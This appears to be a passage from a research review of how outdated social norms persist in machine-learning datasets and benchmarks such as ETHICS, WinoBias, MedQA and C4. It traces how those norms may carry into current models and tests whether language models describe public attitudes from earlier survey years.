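- For justice, duties and everyday morality, five other workers labelled each example again, and the team kept it if at least four agreed.
- For virtues, all three workers who checked a trait had to agree.
- Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The team kept stories with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones.

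The four-out-of-five rule can accept examples on which people are closely divided. Suppose 60 percent of workers would call an act wrong and 40 percent would not. At least four of five randomly chosen workers would agree about 42 percent of the time, and about a fifth of those agreements would be on the minority's answer. Some contested examples therefore probably remain in the dataset with labels that look unanimous. Nobody can check this in the released files, because the team did not save the raw data. The team separately released about 1,000 Reddit stories with nearly even votes, to test whether models can recognise a controversial case.

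*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) kept disagreement in the data. The researchers collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and the headlines of "Dear Abby", an American advice column. Workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Their instructions were to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old. Only 137 people did this work, of whom 89 percent were white and 94 percent had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

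A worker then recorded how good or bad the action is according to each rule, even if the worker disagreed, and estimated how many people would agree, from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Contradictory rules could both stay in the dataset. The dataset therefore keeps more information than ETHICS does, but each agreement figure is a guess about other people's opinions, and for most rules only one worker made it. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules to compare the guesses of different groups. Women and city dwellers expected slightly more agreement than others, while age made no significant difference.

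In another Social Chemistry field, workers rated how legal an action is where they live. Those answers can become factually out of date. A worker in New York who marked recreational cannabis as illegal in 2020 would have been right, but the state legalised it in 2021.

The Commonsense Norm Bank merges judgements from both sources with other datasets, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses it to study current models. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises the Norm Bank for treating the majority vote of three online workers as the correct answer, and points out that combining several datasets does not guarantee a variety of moral views. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) still takes 2,000 test items from ETHICS, though it explicitly does not treat their labels as objective moral truth.

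### Later checks of the moral labels

Researchers have asked people to judge parts of ETHICS again, but apparently nobody has used the new answers to measure how opinion has changed since 2020. Nobody seems to have re-annotated any of Social Chemistry 101.

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), two researchers trained in philosophy, relabelled 100 random examples from each of three parts of ETHICS. They disagreed with 19 percent of the rankings in the part on well-being, which the dataset calls utilitarianism. They attribute the disagreements to poor labels and missing information, not new attitudes. In their sample, 17 percent of the well-being examples and 8 percent of those on duties needed more context. Another 18 percent of the examples on duties tested only whether something was physically possible. The 19 percent can't be read as a rate of moral change over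 the four years between the two labellings, because the judges also changed from online workers to philosophers.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, came closer to the necessary test. They selected 500 ETHICS examples that seemed to require a real moral judgement and had each one labelled by three people from a group of five with a broadly Central European background. The annotators agreed with each other 88.1 percent of the time, and three commercial models matched the annotators' majority on 88 to 89 percent of examples. The paper does not compare the new labels with the original ones. That comparison should be possible because the researchers kept the original example identifiers, but it would mix the effect of six years with the effect of using annotators from Central Europe instead of North America and Britain.

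They also recorded the annotators' reasons, which verdicts alone may not show. In one example, someone refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas all the models called it morally wrong. People could similarly keep a verdict for decades while changing their reasons for it, and checking only the verdicts would not reveal the change.

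*MORABLES* (2025) is a benchmark that asks models to choose the moral of a fable. It replaces some traditional morals, which reflected values that readers may no longer find convincing, with updated ones that still fit the stories. In total, 152 fables needed a new moral or a new wrong answer, but this count includes fixes for ambiguous options, so the number of outdated morals is unknown. Replacing a moral also changes the task, because a model that knows the traditional one may no longer find it among the choices.

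### Tests of bias

Benchmarks designed to detect prejudice can also go out of date. WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues published in 2018, tests whether a program uses stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the meaning shows that "he" is the physician. The test has versions that match occupational stereotypes and versions that contradict them, and it measures bias as the difference in accuracy between the two.

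The makers chose 40 occupations and used US labour statistics of the time to classify them as male or female stereotypes. Women were 48 percent of salespeople and 52 percent of editors, so "salesperson" counted as a male stereotype and "editor" as a female one. A small change in the workforce could reverse either classification. The correct reading of each sentence would stay the same, but some sentences would then be in the wrong group. If a model is 20 percentage points more accurate on sentences that match current stereotypes, and a tenth of each group belongs in the other, the test will show a gap of only 16 points. Updating the statistics would not fully solve this, because stereotypes can differ from employment figures, as Garg and colleagues found for word embeddings.

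Caliskan and colleagues took several of the word lists for their word association tests from psychology experiments of the 1990s, including first names meant to suggest Black or white Americans. Parents' choices of names change, so a list from 1998 increasingly represents older people. A researcher who uses it today may partly measure attitudes towards a generation, and may miss prejudice attached to names that have become common since.

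### A withdrawn rule in medicine

Even medical exam questions, whose answers rest on evidence, can have this problem, because some medical rules have included social categories. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An American formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys appear healthier. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that does not use race.

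The multiplier could affect treatment. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. A white patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would have an estimate of 20.9 and would not. The old rule meets the definition of an outdated norm because it treated race as a biological measurement, which the two societies now reject. The rule also relied on a claim about average creatinine levels, so the dispute was partly scientific.

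MedQA, a widely used collection of medical licensing exam questions, dates from 2020, so its answers predate the change in the recommendation. On any question that depends on the multiplier, an answer based on the old rule would still be marked correct. Nobody seems to have published a count of such questions in MedQA or similar benchmarks. There may be very few, because an exam question can give a patient's kidney function without asking anyone to calculate it.

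Some evidence comes from *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), in which Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, including one about kidney function, five times each. Every chatbot sometimes gave an answer based on race. Those models are too old to represent the ones people use in 2026, and comparable results for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Researchers could run a simple new test by describing two patients who differ only in race and checking whether a model gives them different estimates.

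### How many answers are likely to change

Defenders of these benchmarks can argue that most items have obvious answers. ETHICS labels kicking a dog as wrong, and few people expect that judgement to change. Hendrycks and colleagues provide some support for this view. They had ten Indian workers label each short example of everyday morality in the test set, and the majority matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time. They suspect that many of the differences came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. If labels from another continent differ on at most about 6 percent of these examples, labels collected a few years apart in the same country may differ on fewer.

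Other collections contain far more disagreement. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), annotators judged actions shown with pictures of their settings and disagreed on about half of the 2,200 situations. That benchmark focuses on cases where the setting changes the answer, so its items are probably harder than most. ETHICS has unusually little disagreement because its makers left out the divisive topics on which opinion might be expected to change.

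High agreement today also doesn't guarantee that a judgement will last. In 1958, the polling company Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021 the figure was 94 percent. A 1958 version of ETHICS would almost certainly have kept such a marriage as a clear case, labelled "wrong". The change took decades, though, so it is weak evidence of how many labels from 2020 are already outdated.

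Even a few outdated labels can matter when models have similar scores. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that some of the faulty items checked by hand have answers that depend on convention, and describes such items as poorly suited to ranking models. In the test by Machidon and colleagues, the three commercial models scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other, or about three examples out of 500. Changing a few labels could put a different model first, but would not close the gap of almost ten points between these three and the weakest model tested.

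## How old datasets affect newer systems

An old dataset can contain an outdated norm without affecting any system that people use today. To blame the dataset for something a current system does, a critic has to show four things:

1. The dataset contains the norm.
2. A model trained on the dataset, or a later dataset made from it, takes up the norm.
3. Later training does not remove it.
4. It changes what the finished system does.

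ImageNet's insulting categories for people are enough to establish the first step, but the other three are harder to establish. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only about a third. The critic also needs a comparison, because a system might express the same norm even if nobody had ever used the old dataset.

An outdated norm can reach a new system in four ways. Developers may start from a model trained on old data, reuse an old list of words or categories, build a new dataset from an old one, or use an old benchmark to decide which models to keep.

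### Reused model weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often take the weights, or parameters, of an existing one and fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset for their own task). The new model starts with everything the first one learned.

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for stereotypes in two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2. Both models learned from 1.2 million ImageNet pictures without using the labels. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 to match altered copies of the same picture. Steed and Caliskan adapted the Word Embedding Association Test to pictures. One test measured whether pictures of men were more similar to pictures of careers, and pictures of women to pictures of family life.

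In 8 of 15 tests based on psychological experiments, at least one of the two models had the same bias that people had shown. Both models associated men with careers and women with family. Both also associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons, even with updated pictures, which the researchers had added because the original set included a cutlass and a Walkman.

The models were trained without the labels, so they can't have learned these associations directly from WordNet's words. They learned them from the pictures. At the significance level the researchers used, chance alone would produce about three matches in 15. Eight is well above that, although one of the eight was only a preference for flowers over insects. The other seven tests found nothing significant, including a general test of attitudes to white and Black Americans, but most of them used fewer than ten pictures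 of each group and could easily have missed a bias. The study is good evidence for step 2, but it doesn't show that ImageNet's age matters, because Steed and Caliskan assume that its pictures portray people much as the rest of the web does.

Whether such a bias survives fine-tuning depends partly on what the second dataset contains. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a very simple classifier, which multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight. During fine-tuning, each example changes the weights in proportion to

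(σ(w·x) − y) · x

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, σ(w·x) is the classifier's probability for "yes", and y is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose training on the first dataset produced a large weight for a yellow square in the corner, because many of the dog pictures had one. If no picture in the second dataset has a yellow square, that entry of x is always 0, so the weight never changes.

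The researchers then tested this on real networks. They added yellow squares to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a model on them, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without squares. The fine-tuned models still made more mistakes on pictures with an added square. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning changed the whole network than when it changed only the last layer. Spreading squares evenly across the fine-tuning dataset removed the bias if the whole network could change, but not if only the last layer could.

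Two other experiments used biases closer to ordinary ones. In the first, the researchers selected CelebA faces so that old men and young women were overrepresented, and trained a model to tell old faces from young ones. After they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced for age, the model was still more likely to call a man old. In the second, they planted no bias. ImageNet has a tennis ball category that CIFAR-10 lacks. Pasting a yellow circle onto CIFAR-10 pictures changed the answers of models first trained on ImageNet, but not of models trained on CIFAR-10 alone. This comparison is direct evidence for step 3, since it includes models that never used the older dataset. However, a yellow circle is not a social norm, and the researchers deliberately exaggerated the bias in the CelebA experiment.

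In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to guess a person's occupation from an online biography and, separately, to detect toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they reduced or scrambled the biases it had learned in pretraining, but this made little difference to the occupation classifier. However strongly they corrected RoBERTa beforehand, the classifier recognised surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she".

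For occupations, the fine-tuning data explained much more than pretrained bias did. A 10 percent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in the rate at which the classifier recognised women in that job, relative to men. Removing a typical amount of pretrained bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent. For toxic comments, the two influences were closer in size. A 10 percent increase in toxic comments mentioning a group was associated with 6.3 percent more false alarms about that group, and a large increase in pretrained hostility with 3.7 percent more.

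These figures are correlations. When Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the gap between men and women hardly changed. The share of women in an occupation is probably a proxy for something else, such as how people write about men and women in that job.

The team also removed every comment containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Jewish". A model without pretraining then lost its pattern of bias entirely. RoBERTa's pattern barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between its biases before and after the removal, and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. This fits the yellow square example, because the fine-tuning data had no examples that could correct the model's association with the word. So the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fine-tuning can override an old association if the new data include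 enough relevant examples, but tends to preserve it if they include none. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, were more hopeful about correcting a model before fine-tuning, but acknowledged that challenges remained.

The RoBERTa result is also less reassuring about old datasets than it seems, because fine-tuning datasets go out of date too. If fine-tuning data influences a model more than pretraining text does, a set of toxicity labels from 2018 may affect the model's behavior more than a million pages of Victorian prose in its pretraining data.

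Many people now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. The figures from the models' raw word predictions and those after prompting had correlations of at least 0.94. Training the models to follow instructions reduced the bias somewhat but left much the same pattern.

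A correlation measures whether the pattern of bias across occupations stays the same, not how strong the bias is. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points with a simple prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and since prompting does not change a model's weights, it would be surprising if the pattern had disappeared. Their results still mean that prompting is not a reliable way to remove a bias.

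Evidence on image models from the same year suggests otherwise. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a widely reused type of model trained to match pictures with captions. They connected ten CLIP models, one at a time, to the same language model and trained only a small connecting part, so the combined model could caption pictures and answer questions about them. They compared bias before and after the connection in 28 ways. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the highest was 0.61.

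The likely reason is that the training made the models more alike. The average similarity between their representations of pictures rose from 0.940 to 0.994. But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so Ramos and colleagues could have missed a moderate one. Their method also detects only differences between models. If all ten CLIP models had the same old stereotype to the same degree, and all of it reached the finished systems, the correlation would still be zero.

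### Reused category and word lists

Developers can stop using an old dataset's pictures but keep its vocabulary. OpenAI collected the training data for its first CLIP models by finding pictures whose captions contained a word or phrase from a long list. The company explained in a footnote to its 2021 CLIP paper that it had added every WordNet synset not already on the list.

WordNet had less influence on OpenAI's collection than on ImageNet. OpenAI used the list to choose which pictures to look for, but each picture kept its caption from the web, so no worker had to judge which strangers fit a label such as "snob". Searching for an insult would still add pictures captioned with it. OpenAI never released the collection, so outside researchers can't check how often this happened.

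Researchers also use WordNet to choose what to test. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* measures gender bias with a list of 3,710 words for roles and traits, taken from two earlier studies. The list includes only words with a WordNet entry. This is a sensible way to exclude misspellings and odd phrases, but it also excludes words for social roles if they are too new to be in WordNet.

A list of forbidden words can keep text out of a system's training data. Developers trained the large language models T5 and Switch Transformer on C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019. C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The stock photograph company Shutterstock had published the list, which it used to keep such words out of its search suggestions. Hiding a suggestion affects a user very little, whereas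 C4 lost a whole page whenever one listed word appeared on it.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without this filter. The last row and last column of the table follow from their totals:

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
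| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The filter removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including writing in African American English and discussions of LGBTQ+ identities.

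Such a filter reflects the convention that certain words are unfit for any page, regardless of who uses them or why. It treats a health guide, a news report that quotes an insult and a pornographic advertisement the same way. Step 2 is certain here because the filter works mechanically, but the later steps are less clear. Further training can't restore deleted pages, but it can supply similar text from elsewhere. The counts also don't show how differently T5 would have behaved if C4 had kept those pages. C4 dates from 2019, so developers of newer collections may use better filters.

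### Derivative datasets

When a dataset's makers remove a category, it can remain in copies that people made earlier. Luccioni and Crawford report that ImageNet has had at least five official versions and four unofficial ones, and that TensorFlow Datasets, a popular software library, lists 25. They examined 65 models from the largest dedicated collection of pretrained computer vision models. Developers had trained 24 of them on the full 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers. Only one used the revised version, although 20 of the 65 models were newer than the revision.

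What a derivative dataset inherits depends on how it was built. ImageNet-21K-P, made in 2021, omits every category with fewer than 500 pictures, which leaves 11,221 categories and 87 percent of the images. This rule makes training faster, but it depends only on the number of pictures, so an offensive category with enough of them would remain. ImageNet-V2, made in 2019, contains 10,000 new pictures, labelled by workers who were given the original instructions. The pictures come from about the same period as the originals so that the comparison would be fair. The dataset reuses no old pictures or labels, but any convention in the instructions would have carried over. ImageNet-ReaL, made in 2020, keeps old test pictures and gives them new labels.

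Web collections can also include benchmark material by accident. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained word-for-word copies of test material from many language benchmarks, including 53.6 percent of the sentences in one question-answering test. Much of this material was on the web before anyone made a benchmark from it. The researchers found no case in which C4 had picked up both questions and answers from a finished dataset posted online. Training on C4 would therefore expose a model to many old test sentences without the annotators' labels.

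Derivative datasets satisfy step 2 by construction, but it is less certain that a category affects a finished system. A developer who fine-tunes an ImageNet model for another task usually replaces its last layer, which produces the category names, so a model that could once answer "snob" no longer can. It might still keep some internal features that separate supposed snobs from other people, as the tennis ball experiment suggests. Someone could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on the 2011 version of ImageNet and one on the revised version, and fine-tuning both for the same task.

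### Benchmark scores

An old answer key could influence a model that was never trained on it, because developers usually keep the changes that raise a benchmark score and discard the others. Suppose a share p of a benchmark's answers depends on an outdated norm. Model A follows the present norm and gets a share a of the other answers right. Model B follows the old norm and gets a share b of the others right. Their scores are

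A: (1 − p)a

B: (1 − p)b + p

If a share p of a benchmark's labels is outdated, a model that reproduces those labels can outscore a more accurate one. Consider model A, which gives the current answer on the outdated items, and model B, which gives the outdated answer. If their accuracies on the remaining items are a and b, B scores higher overall whenever a − b is less than p/(1 − p). When 40 of 1,000 labels are outdated, this threshold is about 4.2 percentage points, so a developer who trusts the score would choose B even if A were 4 points more accurate on the other 960 items.

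The effect shrinks quickly when developers use several benchmarks. If this benchmark were one of 20 with equal weight, the old labels would add only 0.2 points to B's average. Developers who check a model's answers by hand may also notice which are outdated.

No study seems to have measured the whole path from outdated norms in a benchmark dataset to bias in a current system. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models. The training dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other factor examined, and the design of the network made little difference. Models tended to be more biased if their developers had filtered the training data to improve results such as accuracy on ImageNet. Filters that used a neural network to select the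 data increased the bias further.

This is evidence that choosing training data to raise a benchmark score can change a model's biases. It doesn't show that the developers' models learned outdated norms from ImageNet's answers. The competition version of ImageNet has only three categories of people, so its answer key contains very few judgements about anyone. More likely, the filters favoured kinds of pictures and captions that happened to include more stereotypes.

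The link between performance and bias was also strongest where bias is harmless. Better models more strongly associated musical instruments with pleasant things and weapons with unpleasant ones (a correlation of 0.78), and did the same for flowers and insects respectively (0.56). For gender, Ghate and colleagues expected a bias in favour of women, which earlier research had found in people. In two of their comparisons, better models instead favoured men more. Selecting models by score can therefore shift different associations in different directions, and the claim that scoring carries old norms into newer systems still rests mostly on argument.

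### Newer data and retired benchmarks

There is a good case that old datasets no longer matter much to leading models. Developers train these models on so much text that a single benchmark almost disappears in it. If each of the 130,000 examples in ETHICS were 50 tokens long, the whole dataset would make up less than one millionth of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Most web text is also fairly recent. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded a sample of C4's pages, and estimated that 92 percent dated from 2011 to 2019. (The archive had records for only about 65 percent of C4's web addresses, and a novel from 1890 that someone put online in 2015 would count as a page from 2015.)

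Recent data can also explain many of the biases in models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* calculates, for each word on a list, how often pictures captioned with that word showed only women rather than only men. These shares accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Words about crime appeared in captions for pictures of men 57 percent more often than expected, and for pictures of people who looked Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected. The pictures and captions came from ordinary web pages, so a stereotype in a current model does not necessarily come from an old benchmark.

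Text datasets have a similar problem. The question-answering model UnifiedQA tended to choose Jewish people when a question was flattering and Arab people when it was unflattering. When Dodge and colleagues counted emotionally loaded words in C4, 73.2 percent of those near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent of those near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in articles from Al Jazeera. Two groups are too few to prove a connection between the dataset and the model's answers, but the example shows how choosing between current sources can matter as much as choosing between old and new ones.

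Newer and larger collections aren't necessarily less biased. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* cites two audits that found more bias with a larger collection of two billion pictures. This is a good reason not to trust new data blindly, but it doesn't support the case against old datasets, because newer collections are another source of the same biases.

Developers also stop using a benchmark once most models get nearly everything right, as they did with MNIST. An outdated answer key can then no longer affect which leading model scores highest. But people often keep a retired benchmark for other purposes. In 2025, ImageNet was still one of the 35 tasks that Ghate and colleagues used to judge CLIP models. Developers also pretrain models on its pictures and use models' ImageNet scores to choose filters for other data.

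The case for ignoring old datasets is strongest for large language models in major languages, which have plenty of recent text and extensive post-training. It is weaker for a small company that fine-tunes an old image model on a few hundred pictures, or trains a comment filter on whatever labelled data it can download. Such a company may have too few new examples to correct what its model learned from the old data. The case is also weaker for languages with little modern text online. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoUnD Framework* that models for these languages can depend disproportionately on religious or historical writing, so their developers can't simply switch to newer data.

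## Whether current language models express the attitudes of earlier years

If old datasets strongly influenced current language models, the models might describe people's attitudes as they were ten or twenty years ago. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers with opinion surveys from different years. The models look up to date in some results and several years behind in others, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers count. When asked directly, models show little sign of expressing the attitudes of a much earlier period. Indirect tests have found harsher associations, including some that resemble American stereotypes of the 1930s.

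### Matching answers to a survey year

Interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. They repeat many questions in each round, or wave, so researchers can see how a country's answers change. To test a language model, a researcher gives it one of these questions and asks what percentage of a population would choose each answer. The researcher then finds the wave whose real percentages are closest to the model's estimates. The model's temporal lag is the number of years between that wave and the most recent one.

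A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For a question with K evenly spaced answers, it is

W = (1/(K − 1)) Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|

Here P(j) and Q(j) are the shares of people in the two sets of results who chose answer j or an earlier one, and the sum covers every answer except the last. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical, and 1 if everyone chose the first answer in one set and the last answer in the other.

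Suppose interviewers asked in 2000 and 2020 whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, with these invented results:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2000 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Survey, 2020 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Model's estimate | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The model's figure for "agree" is 10 points above the 2020 survey, and its total for "agree" and "neither" is also 10 points above, so the distance is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. Compared with the 2000 survey, both differences are 20 points, so the distance is 0.20. The model matches 2020 better, so its lag counts as zero. If opinion changed steadily between the surveys, though, the model's figures would fit 2013 best. The method can't detect this because there was no survey in 2013.

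Researchers compare the percentages for every answer because the most common answer can stay the same while opinion changes. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) gives an example from Bangladesh, where 70.1 percent of people called army rule "very bad" in 1996. By 2018 only 38.9 percent did, but it was still the most common answer. The Wasserstein distance between the two years' answers is about 0.25, a very large change by the standards of these surveys. The example also shows that newer attitudes are not always more liberal.

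This method tests how a model describes a population's attitudes, not what the model itself would recommend. A model could correctly report that most people in a country condemn divorce and still tell a user from that country that divorce isn't wrong. The survey comparisons therefore cover only part of what people mean when they call a model's attitudes outdated.

### Average fit to each survey

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 aligned best with the newest of three World Values Survey waves carried out between 2005 and 2022. They used 75 opinion questions that appeared in all three waves, scored alignment on each as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, and averaged the scores.

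The way Liu and colleagues chose countries favours this result. For each model, they kept only countries whose newest answers the model matched about as well as the average of all countries' answers did. This left five to eight countries per model, after they dropped three models with fewer than five. Since most models matched most countries worse than that average did, a chance match could get a country into the comparison only if it was with the country's newest answers rather than older ones.

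The basic prompt also asked how people in general would answer, without naming a country. A model that always gives fairly liberal answers would match the newest wave in any country that had become more liberal, even without recent information about that country. The result is still evidence against a long lag, but weaker than it first appears.

### Lags in 36 countries

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models about 40 countries by name. Each country had been surveyed three or four times between 1999 and 2023. They combined ten survey items into a position on a two-axis map, rather than comparing questions one by one. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation. They asked each model every question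 ten times, averaged its estimates and placed them on the same map.

The models were fairly accurate about the present. On average, they placed a country 0.15 to 0.24 units from its most recent surveyed position, while the typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Without a country's name in the prompt, the distance was 0.49 to 0.62 units.

Daryani and colleagues then looked for the wave closest to each model's answer when the prompt gave no year. They left out four countries that had hardly changed. The table shows the results for the other 36:

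| Model | Distance to newest wave | One wave earlier | Two waves earlier | Newest wave closest | Average lag in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.155 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 56% | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.316 | 58% | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.257 | 42% | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.227 | 36% | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) |

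The distance columns are consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings. On average, every model fitted the newest wave best, although Claude fitted the previous one almost as well. The lags appear only when each country is assigned to its single closest wave. This method gives a country where an old wave fits slightly better the same weight as one where the newest wave fits much better.

### How errors can look like a lag

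A lag measured back from the newest survey can't be negative, so random errors produce a positive average lag instead of cancelling out. Suppose a country's values moved by equal steps between surveys in 2006, 2012 and 2018. A model's information is fully up to date, but its estimate is always one step off in a random direction. Half the time the estimate matches the 2012 survey, which counts as a lag of six years. The other half, it overshoots to where the country might be in 2024, so the closest survey is 2018 and the lag is zero. The average lag is three years, although the model has no tendency to describe the past.

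Small errors matter more for countries whose values moved away from their starting point and then came back. Such a country's oldest and newest positions are close together, so a small error can produce a lag of 15 years or more.

A model that picked a survey wave at random would pick the newest in about 30 percent of the 36 countries, and its average lag would be roughly 8 years. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better. Claude's 36 percent is only slightly better, and the interval around its lag includes 8 years, so its choices can't be distinguished from chance on this measure alone. However, Claude's average distances grow with the age of the survey, so its answers are not random.

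Random error can't be the whole explanation either, because it would tend to give the least accurate model the longest lag. Qwen was the least accurate but had the second-shortest lag. It placed countries too far towards secular values and self-expression, the direction most of them had been moving in. A model with that bias will often match the newest survey even if its information is old. Claude and GPT placed countries slightly too far towards traditional values, which would lengthen their lags. Some of the differences in lag may therefore come from these biases rather than from how recent each model's information is.

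The newest surveys are also several years old. Daryani and colleagues used data that ended in 2017 for the United States and 2023 for India. A model that described American values exactly as they were in 2017 would have a lag of zero, even though its description would be nine years out of date by 2026. A model that correctly described 2026 values would probably have a lag of zero too. The next wave of the World Values Survey had not been released when Saha and colleagues wrote their paper.

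Researchers could calibrate the method with a vintage language model, such as one trained only on text up to 2005. If that model matched surveys from about 2005, the lag measured by the method would be meaningful. If it matched the newest surveys about as often as other models do, the measure would be mostly noise.

### Matches compared with chance

Saha and colleagues covered more questions and countries. They combined the World Values Survey with the International Social Survey Programme and built 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries. Each pair contains one country's answers to the same question in an early year and a recent year, between 1985 and 2022. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. For each model, they kept the three quarters of cases in which its answers came closest to those from at least one survey year.

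When the prompt gave no year, the newest survey was the closest match in 46 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, an earlier survey fitted better. This sounds as if the models are usually out of date, but many questions had only two survey years to choose from, and others had as many as five. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Saha and colleagues compared the results with a random choice among the available years:

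| Survey years available | Newest year closest | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 36.3% | 30.9% |

These figures imply that, over all questions, a random choice would pick the newest year about 41 percent of the time. Llama picked it 45.9 percent of the time, so its answers leaned slightly toward recent attitudes rather than older ones. When three or more years were available, it matched the oldest year slightly less often than chance would predict.

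The preference may look small partly because many of the questions can't be used to detect one. In about a quarter of the pairs, the distance between the two years' answers was 0.03 or less, which is about what sampling error alone would produce. Choosing the closest year for such a question is little better than guessing, so including these questions moves the overall result towards chance.

These results are more consistent with each other than they look from the headline figures. On average, models describe recent attitudes somewhat better than old ones, but their errors are large enough that their answers on a particular question or country often match an older survey more closely. Some models may actually lag a few years behind current attitudes. None of the figures is evidence that models generally describe people as they were in the 1980s or 1990s.

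### Changes that models miss

Current models have trouble describing how attitudes change. Saha and colleagues asked each model about both years in a pair, giving the year in the prompt. Where attitudes had changed by more than 0.03, the model's estimates for the two years were both closer to the survey from the same one of those years in 80 to 87 percent of cases. For the largest shifts, when a model's estimate changed, it typically changed by only 26 to 40 percent of the real amount. In Canada, for example, attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama gave similar estimates for both years.

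In the International Social Survey Programme data, the models got the direction of large changes right 94 percent of the time for questions about the family, but only about half the time for questions about democracy, social inequality and work. The result for family questions is mildly reassuring, since many of the norms in old datasets concern women and the family.

Daryani and colleagues also tested four models on the six countries where they found that values had changed direction (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), for a total of 24 cases. They counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four cases met both criteria: GPT for Indonesia and Japan, Claude for Japan, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe also turned sharply at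 the right survey, but covered only 19 percent of the distance.

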